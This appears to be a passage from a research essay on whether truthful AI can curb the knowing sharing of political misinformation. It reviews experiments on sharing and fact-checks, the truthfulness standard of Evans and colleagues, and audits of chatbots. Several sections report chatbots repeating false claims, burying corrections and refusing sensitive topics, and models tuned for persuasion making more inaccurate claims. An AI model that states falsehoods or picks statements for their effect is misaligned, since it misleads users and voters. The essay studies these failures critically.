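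But they did not always share when they were uncertain. One interviewee said that he stayed quiet if he had any doubt, to keep the matter from spreading. Some feared that passing on false religious material would make them sinners, and some felt regret and tried to put things right after sharing something false. In the formula, these people gave *L* a high value. Interviews of about 20 minutes can't show how often people held back, and participants may have described themselves as more careful than they were. Still, their reasons for sharing depended on whether the warning was true, so accurate information could help them.

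In workshops with the researchers, participants asked for clear verdicts with reasons, partly so that they could correct falsehoods in family and group chats. The researchers then designed an app with an assistant that could answer questions by text or voice. Nine of the 15 people who tried the app said the assistant was its most valuable feature, but the researchers simulated the AI and did not test whether the app reduced the number of false warnings people shared.

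## Reputation and the audience's knowledge

Petra already knows the post is false, but a correction might still stop her from sharing it if she expects her friends to see the correction and think less of her. That would refute premise 3, which is that correct information changes what people share only by changing what they believe about the claim.

### Declining to read a fact-check

Some people share fewer falsehoods after learning only that a fact-check exists. During the 2019 European election campaign, Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev showed 2,537 French Facebook users two misleading claims by leaders of the far-right party Rassemblement National (*Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts*, 2022). The claims were that 87 percent of French laws come from European directives and that the European Union wants 50 million immigrants by 2050. One group saw only the claims, a second also saw a fact-check,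 and a third could choose whether to see it. Everyone could then share the claims on their own Facebook page.

Among people who saw only the claims, 4.6 percent clicked a button to share them. Sharing was about 45 percent lower in the other two groups, at 2.6 percent among people who were shown the fact-check and 2.5 percent among people who could choose whether to see it. The last result is surprising because only 39 percent of that group chose to see the fact-check.

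Henry and colleagues used people's voting history, sex, religion and other characteristics to predict how often they would have shared the claims without any fact-check. Compared with those predictions, people who chose to see the fact-check shared the claims 39 percent less often, and those who declined to see it shared them 60 percent less often. The people who declined had learned nothing new about European laws or immigration.

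This is only weak evidence against premise 3. The offer of a fact-check may have suggested to people that the claims were false, in which case it did change their beliefs. People who found the claims boring would also tend to skip the fact-check and share nothing. The prediction can't fully account for this, so the 60 percent figure is probably too high.

### Three motives for sharing

In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) tried to separate belief from other influences on whether people share political news, using a second experiment and a mathematical model. In the model, a sender decides whether to share a story with followers. Some senders and followers are "informed", meaning they know whether the story is true. The sender has three motives: to seem informed (reputation), to win followers over to the sender's politics (persuasion), and to show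 which side the sender is on (signalling).

Informed people rarely share false stories, so an informed follower who sees one will conclude that the sender probably isn't informed. The story also won't persuade that follower, who knows to ignore it. But sharing it may be a good signal of loyalty, since only a committed partisan would accept the damage to their reputation.

Guriev and colleagues show that, in the model, the value of sharing a story comes to

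V = α₀ + α₁T + α₂P + α₃TP

T is the probability the sender assigns to the story being true. P is how well the story fits the sender's politics, and is negative if the story favours the other side. α₀ is the story's general appeal, such as how entertaining it is. α₁ is positive because true stories are better for the sender's reputation, and α₂ is positive because stories that fit the sender's politics are better for persuasion and signalling.

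If persuasion matters enough relative to signalling, α₃ is positive, so political fit is worth more when the story is probably true. If signalling dominates, α₃ is negative, and political fit is worth more when the story is probably false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α₀ is 0, α₁ is 0.5, α₂ is 1 and the story has a P of 1. For a persuader whose α₃ is 1, sharing the story is worth 1 if it is certainly false and 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 if it is certainly true. For a signaller whose α₃ is −1, sharing it is worth 1 if it is certainly false and 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 if it is certainly true. Learning that the story is false would therefore make the persuader less keen to share it and the signaller more keen.

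### The experiment on Twitter users

Shortly before the 2022 midterm elections, Guriev and colleagues showed four tweets to 3,501 American Twitter users. Two were true, one about student debt relief and the other about school bathrooms in Florida. Of the two false tweets, one claimed that Joe Biden was adding more tax agents than the country has detectives, and the other claimed that the Supreme Court had voted to ban condoms. Participants could share one tweet or none.

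A control group made this choice straight away, and 28 percent of them chose a false tweet while 30 percent chose a true one. The other participants first encountered one of four interventions, which changed these figures as follows:

| Intervention | Change in sharing false tweets (percentage points) | Change in sharing true tweets (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| An extra click to confirm | −3.6 | No clear change |
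| A warning that much false news circulates on social media | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| An offer of fact-checks of the two false tweets | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Questions about each tweet's accuracy and political slant | −14.1 | No clear change |

The warning, the fact-checks and the questions reduced the sharing of false tweets by similar amounts, given the margin of error. Guriev and colleagues prefer the warning because it also increased the sharing of true tweets. But part of that increase may be due to the study's design. Participants could share only one tweet, so someone who decided against a false one could share a true one instead. Lemoli raises the possibility of such switching in comments on *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*. On a real feed, people can share as many posts as they like, so rejecting a false post doesn't free them to share a true one.

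### Belief, reputation and effort

Participants also estimated the probability that each tweet was true, and could earn money for accurate estimates. Guriev and colleagues used these estimates to divide the effect of each intervention into three parts. The first is the change in what people believed about the tweets. The second is the change in how much weight they gave to truth rather than politics, which the researchers interpret as concern for reputation. The third is the effort that the intervention added to sharing. For each part, they calculated how much people would have shared if only that part had changed.

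Changes in belief contributed almost nothing, even for the fact-checks. On average, the control group thought the false tweets had a 38.9 percent chance of being true. Offering fact-checks lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by 5.3.

Reputation and effort explained nearly all the effects. Every intervention made people give more weight to truth relative to persuasion, and the warning did so most. Effort mattered mainly for the fact-checks and the questions. Among people who found the tweets equally worth sharing, those offered fact-checks were 19.8 percentage points less likely than the control group to share anything, and those asked questions were 14.7 points less likely. The extra click and the warning each reduced sharing by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. The added effort explains why the fact-checks reduced the sharing of true tweets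 too. A note that appeared only under false posts would not have this drawback.

The fact-checks reduced sharing while barely changing beliefs, but this doesn't necessarily refute premise 3. They may have reduced sharing mostly by being tedious and by reminding people to think about truth, and neither effect depends on the correct information they contained.

The small contribution of belief also reflects how little these fact-checks changed people's minds. About a quarter of the people offered them opened neither, and only 42 percent opened the one about tax agents, although few were certain that this claim was false. A fact-check that convinced everyone would have lowered the average estimate by 38.9 points, over six times as much as this one did. Participants were much more willing to share tweets they thought were true, so such a fact-check would probably have prevented a good deal of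 sharing by changing beliefs. Guriev and colleagues conclude that cheap automatic flags, even if they make more mistakes, would be more effective than careful professional fact-checks, but that may not hold for fact-checks that convince more people.

The evidence for reputation is also indirect, because the experiment changed nothing about the audience. Participants' followers didn't see the warnings or fact-checks, and didn't know there was an experiment. The researchers observed that people gave more weight to truth. In their model, this must come from reputation, because the model includes no other reason to prefer true stories. But Omar might prefer them because he dislikes misleading people, even if nobody would find out. Pennycook and colleagues' inattention account could also explain the results, without involving followers.

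### Four tweets and a first click

In the experiment, α₃ was positive, which suggests that persuasion matters more than signalling. This would be encouraging, because a persuader gains little from sharing a story that the audience knows is false. However, participants disagreed about which party the two false tweets favoured, so sharing them may have been a poor way to signal loyalty. Lemoli was surprised that partisan motives mattered so little in such an important election. The estimates are also averages, which could hide a minority of people like Petra.

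Participants came from a paid survey panel, and Lemoli notes that they did not represent Twitter users overall. The main results also count a choice made within the survey rather than a retweet. In the control group, 57.7 percent of participants chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3 percent completed all the steps needed to post it. Similarly, of the 302 people in the French experiment who said they wanted to share the false claims, 82 clicked the share button and 21 confirmed their choice on the next page. People who drop out may be less committed than those who finish, so an intervention that changes the first choice may have less effect on what circulates.

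For a later experiment, Guriev (2024) registered a plan called *Motivations to share true and false information online*, which increased the number of tweets to 40 and called for about 10,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter). Each participant would see four tweets: a true one from a liberal outlet, a true one from a conservative outlet, a false one that favoured Democrats and a false one that favoured Republicans. This avoids the problem of false tweets that don't clearly favour either party. According to *Fighting misinformation with truth*, an article about an experiment of this size during the 2024 presidential campaign, asking people to think before sharing can again outperform fact-checking. But users often struggled to tell true news from false, and the interventions worked much better when the true stories were uncontroversial.

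### Simulating a better-informed audience

Guriev and colleagues also used their model to estimate how sharing would change if more people were informed. They counted as informed only the 4 percent of participants who had rated all four tweets correctly and with complete certainty. When they simulated raising this share to 6 percent among both senders and followers, the sharing of false tweets fell by 6.6 percentage points and the sharing of true tweets rose by 13.1.

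Most of this change came from senders' expectations about their followers. Only 2 percent of senders became informed, so their new knowledge could directly reduce the sharing of false tweets by at most 2 percentage points. The other senders knew no more than before, but they expected a larger share of their followers to recognise a false story, remain unpersuaded by it and think less of them for sharing it.

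Premise 3 leaves out this mechanism, but the size of the effect depends on the model. In the formula, α₁ is proportional to the fraction of followers who are informed, so raising that fraction from 4 to 6 percent increases the reputational value of truth by half if nothing else changes. Someone with 200 followers would then have 12 who recognise a false story instead of 8. The simulation assumes that senders know about this change and adjust, but few real users would notice it. Lemoli also thinks the requirement of complete certainty may be too strict. If 40 percent of people already count as informed under a looser definition, another 2 percentage points would make much less difference.

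A visible AI fact-check would be easier for senders to notice and could inform most of a post's readers at once. The simulation might therefore underestimate its effect, at least on people who care what informed readers think of them.

But the simulation can't show whether a better-informed audience would deter Petra. To solve the model, Guriev and colleagues focused on the case where a sender who knows that a story is false never shares it. The simulated senders who hold back are unsure whether the story is true, so they are more like the man who shares the post just in case.

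### Correcting people in public

A field experiment suggests that a public correction can affect what people say next. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, to study 55 members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly chose one politician from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before. Pagella Politica then published a fact-check and tagged the politician on Twitter.

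The ten politicians who received a fact-check had been making an average of 0.67 incorrect statements a week. Compared with their colleagues, they made about 0.38 fewer a week afterwards, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the researchers chose people who had just made a mistake. They checked for this by repeating the analysis as if other eligible politicians had received the fact-checks. Those politicians also improved, but by less than half as much on average.

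Mattozzi and colleagues doubt that the politicians had simply made honest mistakes and learned to be more careful. Politicians who had already received a negative fact-check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as the others, and the fact-checks did not lead politicians to make more correct statements. The researchers think it more likely that each further public correction hurts a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters lose patience or because it damages the politician's career or self-image.

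If the researchers are right, correct information restrained these politicians by threatening their reputations. This is better evidence against premise 3 than the Twitter experiment, because the corrections were public and the researchers observed what people said. But only ten politicians received a fact-check, and they had more to lose than most social media users. The researchers also did not directly measure what the politicians believed.

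The fact-checks also led politicians to replace some of their incorrect statements with vague ones that nobody could check. Petra could do the same by posting that the senator despises veterans, which no voting record can disprove. Her friends would then avoid a false belief about the vote, but they might still form the same mistaken impression of the senator.

Ordinary users also respond when fact-checkers examine stories they have shared. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compared stories that the French news agency AFP checked for Facebook with similar ones that its journalists discussed but did not check. Fact-checking reduced the circulation of misinformation by about 8 percent and more than doubled the rate at which users deleted posts sharing the checked stories. Users who had shared these stories also became less likely to share misinformation later.

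Some of the people who deleted posts may have been embarrassed, but others may just have learned, as Ruth did, that the story was false. Besides informing people, Facebook labelled posts that fact-checkers had rated false and reduced their distribution, as Indicator's *An 18 month study found that fact checking on Facebook reduced engagement* explains. Users may have deleted posts or become more careful to avoid these penalties, so the study doesn't show how much of the change was due to reputation.

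### An audience that knows but doesn't mind

A sender's reputation suffers only if followers both know that a post is false and hold it against the sender. Let *n* be the fraction of followers who know, *d* the fraction of those who disapprove, *L* the cost to the sender if every follower disapproved, and *b* the benefit of showing which side the sender is on. The sender shares the post if

b > ndL

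Suppose that, for Petra, *b* is 2 and *L* is 10. If a tenth of her friends know that the post is false and half of those disapprove, she expects to lose 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, so she shares it. A visible correction that raises *n* to 0.9 increases the expected loss to 4.5, which deters her. But if her friends detest the senator too, perhaps only a tenth of those who know would disapprove. The expected loss with the correction is then 0.9, so she still shares the post. Even if every friend knew the truth, she would expect to lose only 1.

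For people like Petra, then, a better-informed audience may make no difference. It could backfire if a correction raises *b* as well as *n*, as the theory of loyalty signals suggests. The effect could also vary between platforms. Petra's followers on X may nearly all share her politics, while her Facebook friends may include colleagues and relatives who would be appalled.

Sisak and Denter (2025), in *Information Sharing with Social Image Concerns and the Spread of Fake News*, use a different model to examine when concern for one's image helps. They consider both the desire to seem good at telling real news from fake and the desire to show one's worldview. In their model, people with high ability can check a story with almost no effort, while for everyone else checking takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

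When people want to seem good at telling real stories from fake ones, those who are good at it share only stories they have verified. The others can't tell which stories are fake, but they sometimes share surprising ones anyway, because staying silent would also suggest that they lack this ability. If fake stories tend to be more surprising than real ones, encouraging people to care about seeming accurate may therefore increase the proportion of fakes they share. Such encouragement also works only if senders expect at least some followers to check what they share. A cheap and reliable AI fact-checker could help with both problems by letting ordinary senders verify stories before sharing them and letting followers catch senders who didn't.

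When people want to show their worldview, those with strong views share stories that match those views, and moderates tend to stay silent. The headline alone shows where the sender stands, so neither the sender nor the followers need to know whether the story is true. Making stories easier to check would not remove this reason for sharing. Sisak and Denter think accuracy prompts may still help if they shift people's attention from showing their worldview to looking competent. It is unclear whether Petra would respond to a prompt, because she can already tell that the post is false and does not seem to mind looking careless to people who disagree with her.

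To tell the two motives apart, a test of premise 3 would have to use stories that participants know are false. It would also have to vary whether the audience will see a correction and, as Marie and Petersen did, whose side the audience is on. In a friendly group, the correction should still reduce sharing if reputation matters most, but should make little difference or even increase sharing if people mainly want to show loyalty.

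## Truthful AI as a standard

Evans and colleagues proposed truthful AI mainly as a limit on what AI systems may say, whereas premise 2 of the pessimistic argument is that truthful AI only gives people correct information. They worried that companies would train systems to make whatever statements best achieve some goal, such as sales or clicks, and that a single system could then tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. A standard that prevented this would reduce the supply of falsehoods even if people learned nothing new from it.

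### Truthfulness, honesty and negligence

Evans and colleagues define two properties as conditions on every statement S that a system makes:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

A system that believes the false post about the senator might tell Ruth that the vote took place. It would be honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues base their standard on truthfulness because evaluators can check statements against the facts, whereas nobody yet knows how to establish what an AI system believes, or whether it believes anything. Enforcing honesty alone could also encourage false beliefs. If training rewards a system both for making false sales claims and for saying only what it believes, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the claims.

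Since no system can be right about everything, the proposed standard is to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Evaluators would first use everything known at the time of the evaluation to judge how likely the statement was to be false. They would then ask whether an AI system could have realised this when it made the statement, perhaps by putting the same question to other systems. If nearly all of them gave a better answer, the falsehood was negligent. The standard would therefore become stricter as AI improved.

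A human lie normally involves an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to software. Evans and colleagues instead call an AI's statement a lie if it is false and the system selected it because it served the speaker's interests, with little or no regard for truth. Suppose a sales system tries thousands of sentences on customers and keeps the ones that sell the most hats. Any false sentence it keeps counts as a lie, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone. Evans and colleagues most want to prevent lies of this kind, but they would prohibit negligent falsehoods in general, rather than only lies, so that evaluators don't have to work out why a system made a statement.

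### How the standard might improve public epistemics

People may believe falsehoods they hear from AI systems. Those who have learned to distrust AI will reject the falsehoods, but will also reject true statements if they can't tell the difference. Evans and colleagues argue that a well-enforced standard would reduce both problems, because there would be fewer falsehoods to believe and people would have good reason to trust what AI systems said. As people came to rely on these systems for news, education and research, they would know more about candidates and policies and make better decisions as voters.

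For this to work, people need to know which systems meet the standard, since otherwise they have no more reason to trust AI than before. AI also has to be an important source of their political beliefs. But people also learn from friends like Petra. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that citizens learn from friends, as well as from newspapers and schools.

"Truthful AI: Developing and Governing AI That Does Not Lie" proposes two kinds of institution. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Both could miss falsehoods. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in every thousand answers, certifiers need many thousands of test questions to estimate the rate, and the questions have to resemble what real users ask. A company might also have one system certified and release another. Adjudicators can examine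 what systems say to real users, but only if someone has recorded the conversation and complained about it.

Competition alone might produce truthful systems, but Evans and colleagues doubt that it would produce enough. Buyers can't detect every falsehood, and some of the benefit of a more trusting society goes to other people.

### Who decides what is true

Governments or other powerful groups could use such institutions for propaganda or censorship. A ruling party might appoint sympathetic adjudicators, and their decisions could last for decades if later adjudicators treated them as precedents or relied on AI systems the earlier ones had approved.

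To reduce this risk, Evans and colleagues would let AI systems express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. They would also base rulings on evidence rather than precedent, and divide the work between several bodies or decentralise it, as Wikipedia and prediction markets do. They concede that having more bodies makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one.

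Critics think this is too optimistic. Prediction markets work well because events soon show who was right, but no event will settle why one social group earns more than another. People on the right have long complained of bias at Wikipedia and in universities, which are decentralised too. Another objection is that certification would make a captured system more harmful, because more people would trust it.

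Evans and colleagues reply in part that much of the benefit would come from uncontroversial questions. The senator's vote is one of these, since it is on the official record. But the veteran who shared the post cares more about whether she has neglected veterans, which is controversial. Adjudicators who avoided capture by leaving controversial questions alone could correct the claim about the vote but could not address the veteran's grievance.

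### What the standard leaves out

The standard applies only to AI systems, so Petra can still type the false claim herself. It is less clear how the standard applies if she asks a chatbot to write the post. Evans and colleagues hope for systems that would not lie even when instructed to, but they also allow fiction if the system makes clear that it is fiction. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could introduce Petra's post as a false claim she asked it to write, or a mock news report about the senator as satire. Petra could then copy the text without the introduction, and her friends would see the same post as before, even though the chatbot had met the standard.

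A developer could go further and make its chatbot refuse to write false claims about real people, but that would also block some satire and historical fiction. The proposal concerns systems that make statements in ordinary language, so it does not cover AI-generated images, such as one of the senator padlocking a hospital.

The most important omission may be true statements that mislead. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be "broadly truthful", which includes avoiding such statements, but they think the idea is too vague to enforce. Suppose the senator voted against a bill to fund veterans' hospitals because she preferred a more generous one. An AI system could truthfully write that she voted against money for veterans' hospitals, which would give readers much the same impression as Petra's post.

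Misleading truths can do more damage than falsehoods. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much different kinds of Facebook content discouraged Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times the impact of content that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. A typical unflagged item might be an accurate article about the rare case of a healthy young person who died after vaccination. MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the unflagged content was less persuasive per view, but far more people saw it.

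This comparison doesn't show that the falsehoods were harmless. Facebook reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and more people might have seen them without fact-checking. Some unflagged content may also have been false. But the gap is so large that removing every false statement could still have left most of the harm.

Evans and colleagues offer a partial answer, "truthfulness amplification". A user who suspects that a truthful system is misleading them can ask it whether spending a day researching the subject would change their opinion much. If it would, the system must say so or decline to answer, which would itself be suspicious. Someone could ask the same question about a news story. But this helps only people who think to ask, and they have little reason to ask when the story is accurate.

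### How truthful chatbots are now

Current chatbots correct most of the political falsehoods people ask them about. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The testers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, then put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with internet access. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

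On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR also found that the chatbots left false stories completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often than that first page.

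Some of the other answers contained a correction that many readers would miss. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

Google objected that people rarely ask questions like these, and tests of more ordinary questions give different results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study that asked seven AI tools how to vote in the American midterm elections. In October 2026, 13.9 percent of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth, although both companies disputed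 parts of the findings. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Many of the errors would probably count as negligent, because other systems could answer the same questions correctly.

Stricter tests find more errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That study counted even a single wrong detail in a long answer, whereas NPR judged only the central claims.

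An answer can also be accurate but come from a source with an agenda. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about elections. Nearly half cited at least one partisan website designed to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

Refusals complicate these comparisons. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same period, according to The Decoder, the share of questions they refused to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. If they debunked the claim in all remaining cases, debunks rose from 51 to 65 percent, so the chatbots were correcting more falsehoods even though they had become less truthful. NewsGuard's *Quarterly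 AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a lower rate of repeating false claims, just over 28 percent, but it covered a different set of chatbots and claims.

A chatbot that refuses every difficult question would satisfy the standard but inform nobody. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss topics that are sensitive in Beijing. A censored chatbot could still be truthful in the sense that Evans and colleagues propose, because declining to answer is not stating a falsehood.

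### If the sharers already know

Truthful AI could reduce misinformation in three ways. AI systems could produce fewer falsehoods, readers could learn from a chatbot that a post is false, and sharers could learn this before they pass it on. If every sharer already knew the truth, correcting sharers would achieve nothing, but informing readers would work as well as before, because what a sharer knows doesn't affect what readers know.

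Suppose people share a false post 100 times, each share reaches 50 new readers, and 30 percent of those readers believe it. The post then creates 1,500 false beliefs. Let *q* be the fraction of people who ask a chatbot about the post, and *a* the fraction of those people whom the answer convinces. As before, *k* is the fraction of shares that come from people who know the post is false or do not care. The proportion of false beliefs that the chatbot prevents is then

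- *qa* if readers ask
- *qa*(1 − *k*) if sharers ask before sharing

If *q* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.75, readers who ask prevent 225 false beliefs, whatever *k* is. Sharers who ask prevent about 200 if *k* is 0.1, but only 45 if *k* is 0.8.

These figures are probably optimistic for both groups. People who find a post convincing may be the least likely to check it, a correct answer won't convince everyone, and a wrong answer could make someone more confident in the falsehood. But the comparison shows why Petra's knowledge matters less than the pessimistic argument implies. If readers become better informed while she keeps sharing, that counts against the claim in premise 4 that public epistemics can't improve much until such sharing falls. Informed readers might also deter some knowing sharers who care about their reputations.

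Informing readers still supplies correct information, so it is consistent with premise 2, but reducing the falsehoods that AI produces is not. If a chatbot declines to invent a story about the senator, one fewer false story circulates, even though nobody has learned anything.

How much a truthfulness standard for AI can help depends on how much misinformation comes from AI. Lawfare cites several analyses of the 2024 American presidential election that found falsehoods still came from older methods, such as crudely edited videos, memes and manipulated headlines. That may be changing, since NPR reports that propagandists now use AI to write more articles. Lawfare sees a greater threat in chatbots that absorb propaganda and repeat it to their users. The standard suits this problem well because the user wants a true answer and the developer usually wants to provide one.

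### Choosing a less truthful model

The standard is less useful against people who want falsehoods. Petra barely needs AI to write one sentence about a senator. But the man who wants the political system to collapse might want to use AI to argue with strangers all day. If one model refused, he could try another.

Evans and colleagues expected this problem. If only a few companies have capable systems, regulators can control those companies. Once many developers have them, some will be beyond the reach of the law, and demand for systems that lie will tempt some developers to supply them. One solution they suggest is for app stores and other platforms to admit only certified systems. That would protect people who use those platforms to talk to an AI, but the man could still generate text elsewhere and post it as his own.

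He wouldn't need an expensive model either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), AI models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on political issues. The researchers trained a second model to predict how persuasive each reply would be. At each turn, the first model generated at least 12 replies, and the researchers sent the participant the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9 on a 100-point scale of agreement, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o.

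Evans and colleagues worried about this kind of selection, which rewards statements for their effect regardless of whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 percent of them accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than when simply told to be persuasive. Yet only 62 percent of the claims a 2025 version of GPT-4o made under this instruction were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

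In the most persuasive conditions, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of these were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims, and 16 percent were inaccurate. That amounts to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about 0.9 overall.

The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a larger Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the proportion of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, models that made more claims were more persuasive, but the number of inaccurate claims made no clear difference after controlling for the total. These results are some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing a conversation with information.

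If they are right, developers could make a persuasive system truthful without making it much less persuasive, so they would have less reason to resist a standard. But a political campaign could meet the standard and still sway voters with many true claims that all favour one side.

Readers can also choose a less truthful model. Evans and colleagues doubt that customers will insist on truthfulness unless society already expects it of AI. Ruth, for example, might prefer a chatbot that shares her opinion of the senator. Others may end up with a less reliable model without wanting falsehoods. Lin and Blachez note that Western businesses are adopting Chinese models because they cost less.

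## AI fact-checks and what readers believe

According to Premise 4, public epistemics can't improve much until people knowingly share fewer falsehoods. This would be wrong if AI improved what Petra's readers believe or trust while she kept posting them. Researchers have studied this possibility by having people discuss a claim privately with a chatbot, or by showing them a chatbot's verdict on a headline.

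Nearly all experiments on AI fact-checks measure what people believe afterwards, or something close to it, such as trust in a headline. A few measure sharing, but only through hypothetical questions or mock posts. Researchers almost never record what participants actually post afterwards.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model made by OpenAI, condensed each theory into a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The analysis included only people who gave at least 50. The researchers then gave the model each person's reasons and had it argue against the theory over three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes.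 A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs make better companions than cats.

Among people who discussed their theory, confidence in it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of them ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so most became less sure of the theory without coming to reject it. When the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months, their average confidence had not measurably risen. People who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world changed less, by about 6 points.

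Participants in the second experiment also became more willing to unfollow or ignore accounts that promote the theory. The researchers did not ask participants whether they would share the theory, and did not record what participants shared.

In 2026 the journal Science warned readers about problems with the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which cut the main analyses from 2,190 people to 2,044. The average reduction in belief was still about 20 percent, although the estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction and may be slightly off. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the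 political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

A short conversation with an AI can make people's beliefs more accurate for at least two months, unless many of those who originally endorsed the false claims didn't believe them and were showing an attitude or loyalty (expressive responding).

### Why the conversations work

Influential theories hold that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy psychological needs, such as feeling in control or unique. If so, facts should do little to change their minds. Costello and colleagues suggested instead that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general to address each believer's own evidence.

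Later experiments mostly support this view. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted through most of the changes. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* that such experiments show the effect depends mainly on relevant facts and evidence. Who delivers them seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which some of the 955 participants thought they were talking to a person. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that the conversations worked whether or not people knew they were talking to an AI.

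Facts can change even beliefs that are tied to group identity. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI made them less confident in these claims, and arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to the information behind their claims. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a similar effect among 1,224 Americans who endorsed such theories. The conversations also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants whose attitudes were initially unfavourable. Ruth's dislike of the senator therefore needn't prevent her from accepting a good correction.

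PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes an analysis by Stasielowicz, which found that examining a conspiracy theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helped. So an AI that showed Ruth the senator's voting record would probably do more good than one that told her to be careful online.

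But specific facts are often scarce when a rumour starts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among people who suspected a conspiracy, talking to an AI reduced belief in their theory by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. It also reduced belief by about 6 points more than reading a list of 15 facts about the event. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model used less evidence and more often urged people to be patient and consult credible sources. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly claimed that he had not been murdered.

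A correction would be more useful if it also helped people judge the next rumour better. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property. People who had discussed their theory about the first attempt with the AI were less likely to think that the truth about this incident would stay hidden. But in the Kirk experiment, the conversations had no clear effect on beliefs about a later shooting at a Michigan church. Neither experiment measured sharing or intentions to share.

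### Arguing for a falsehood

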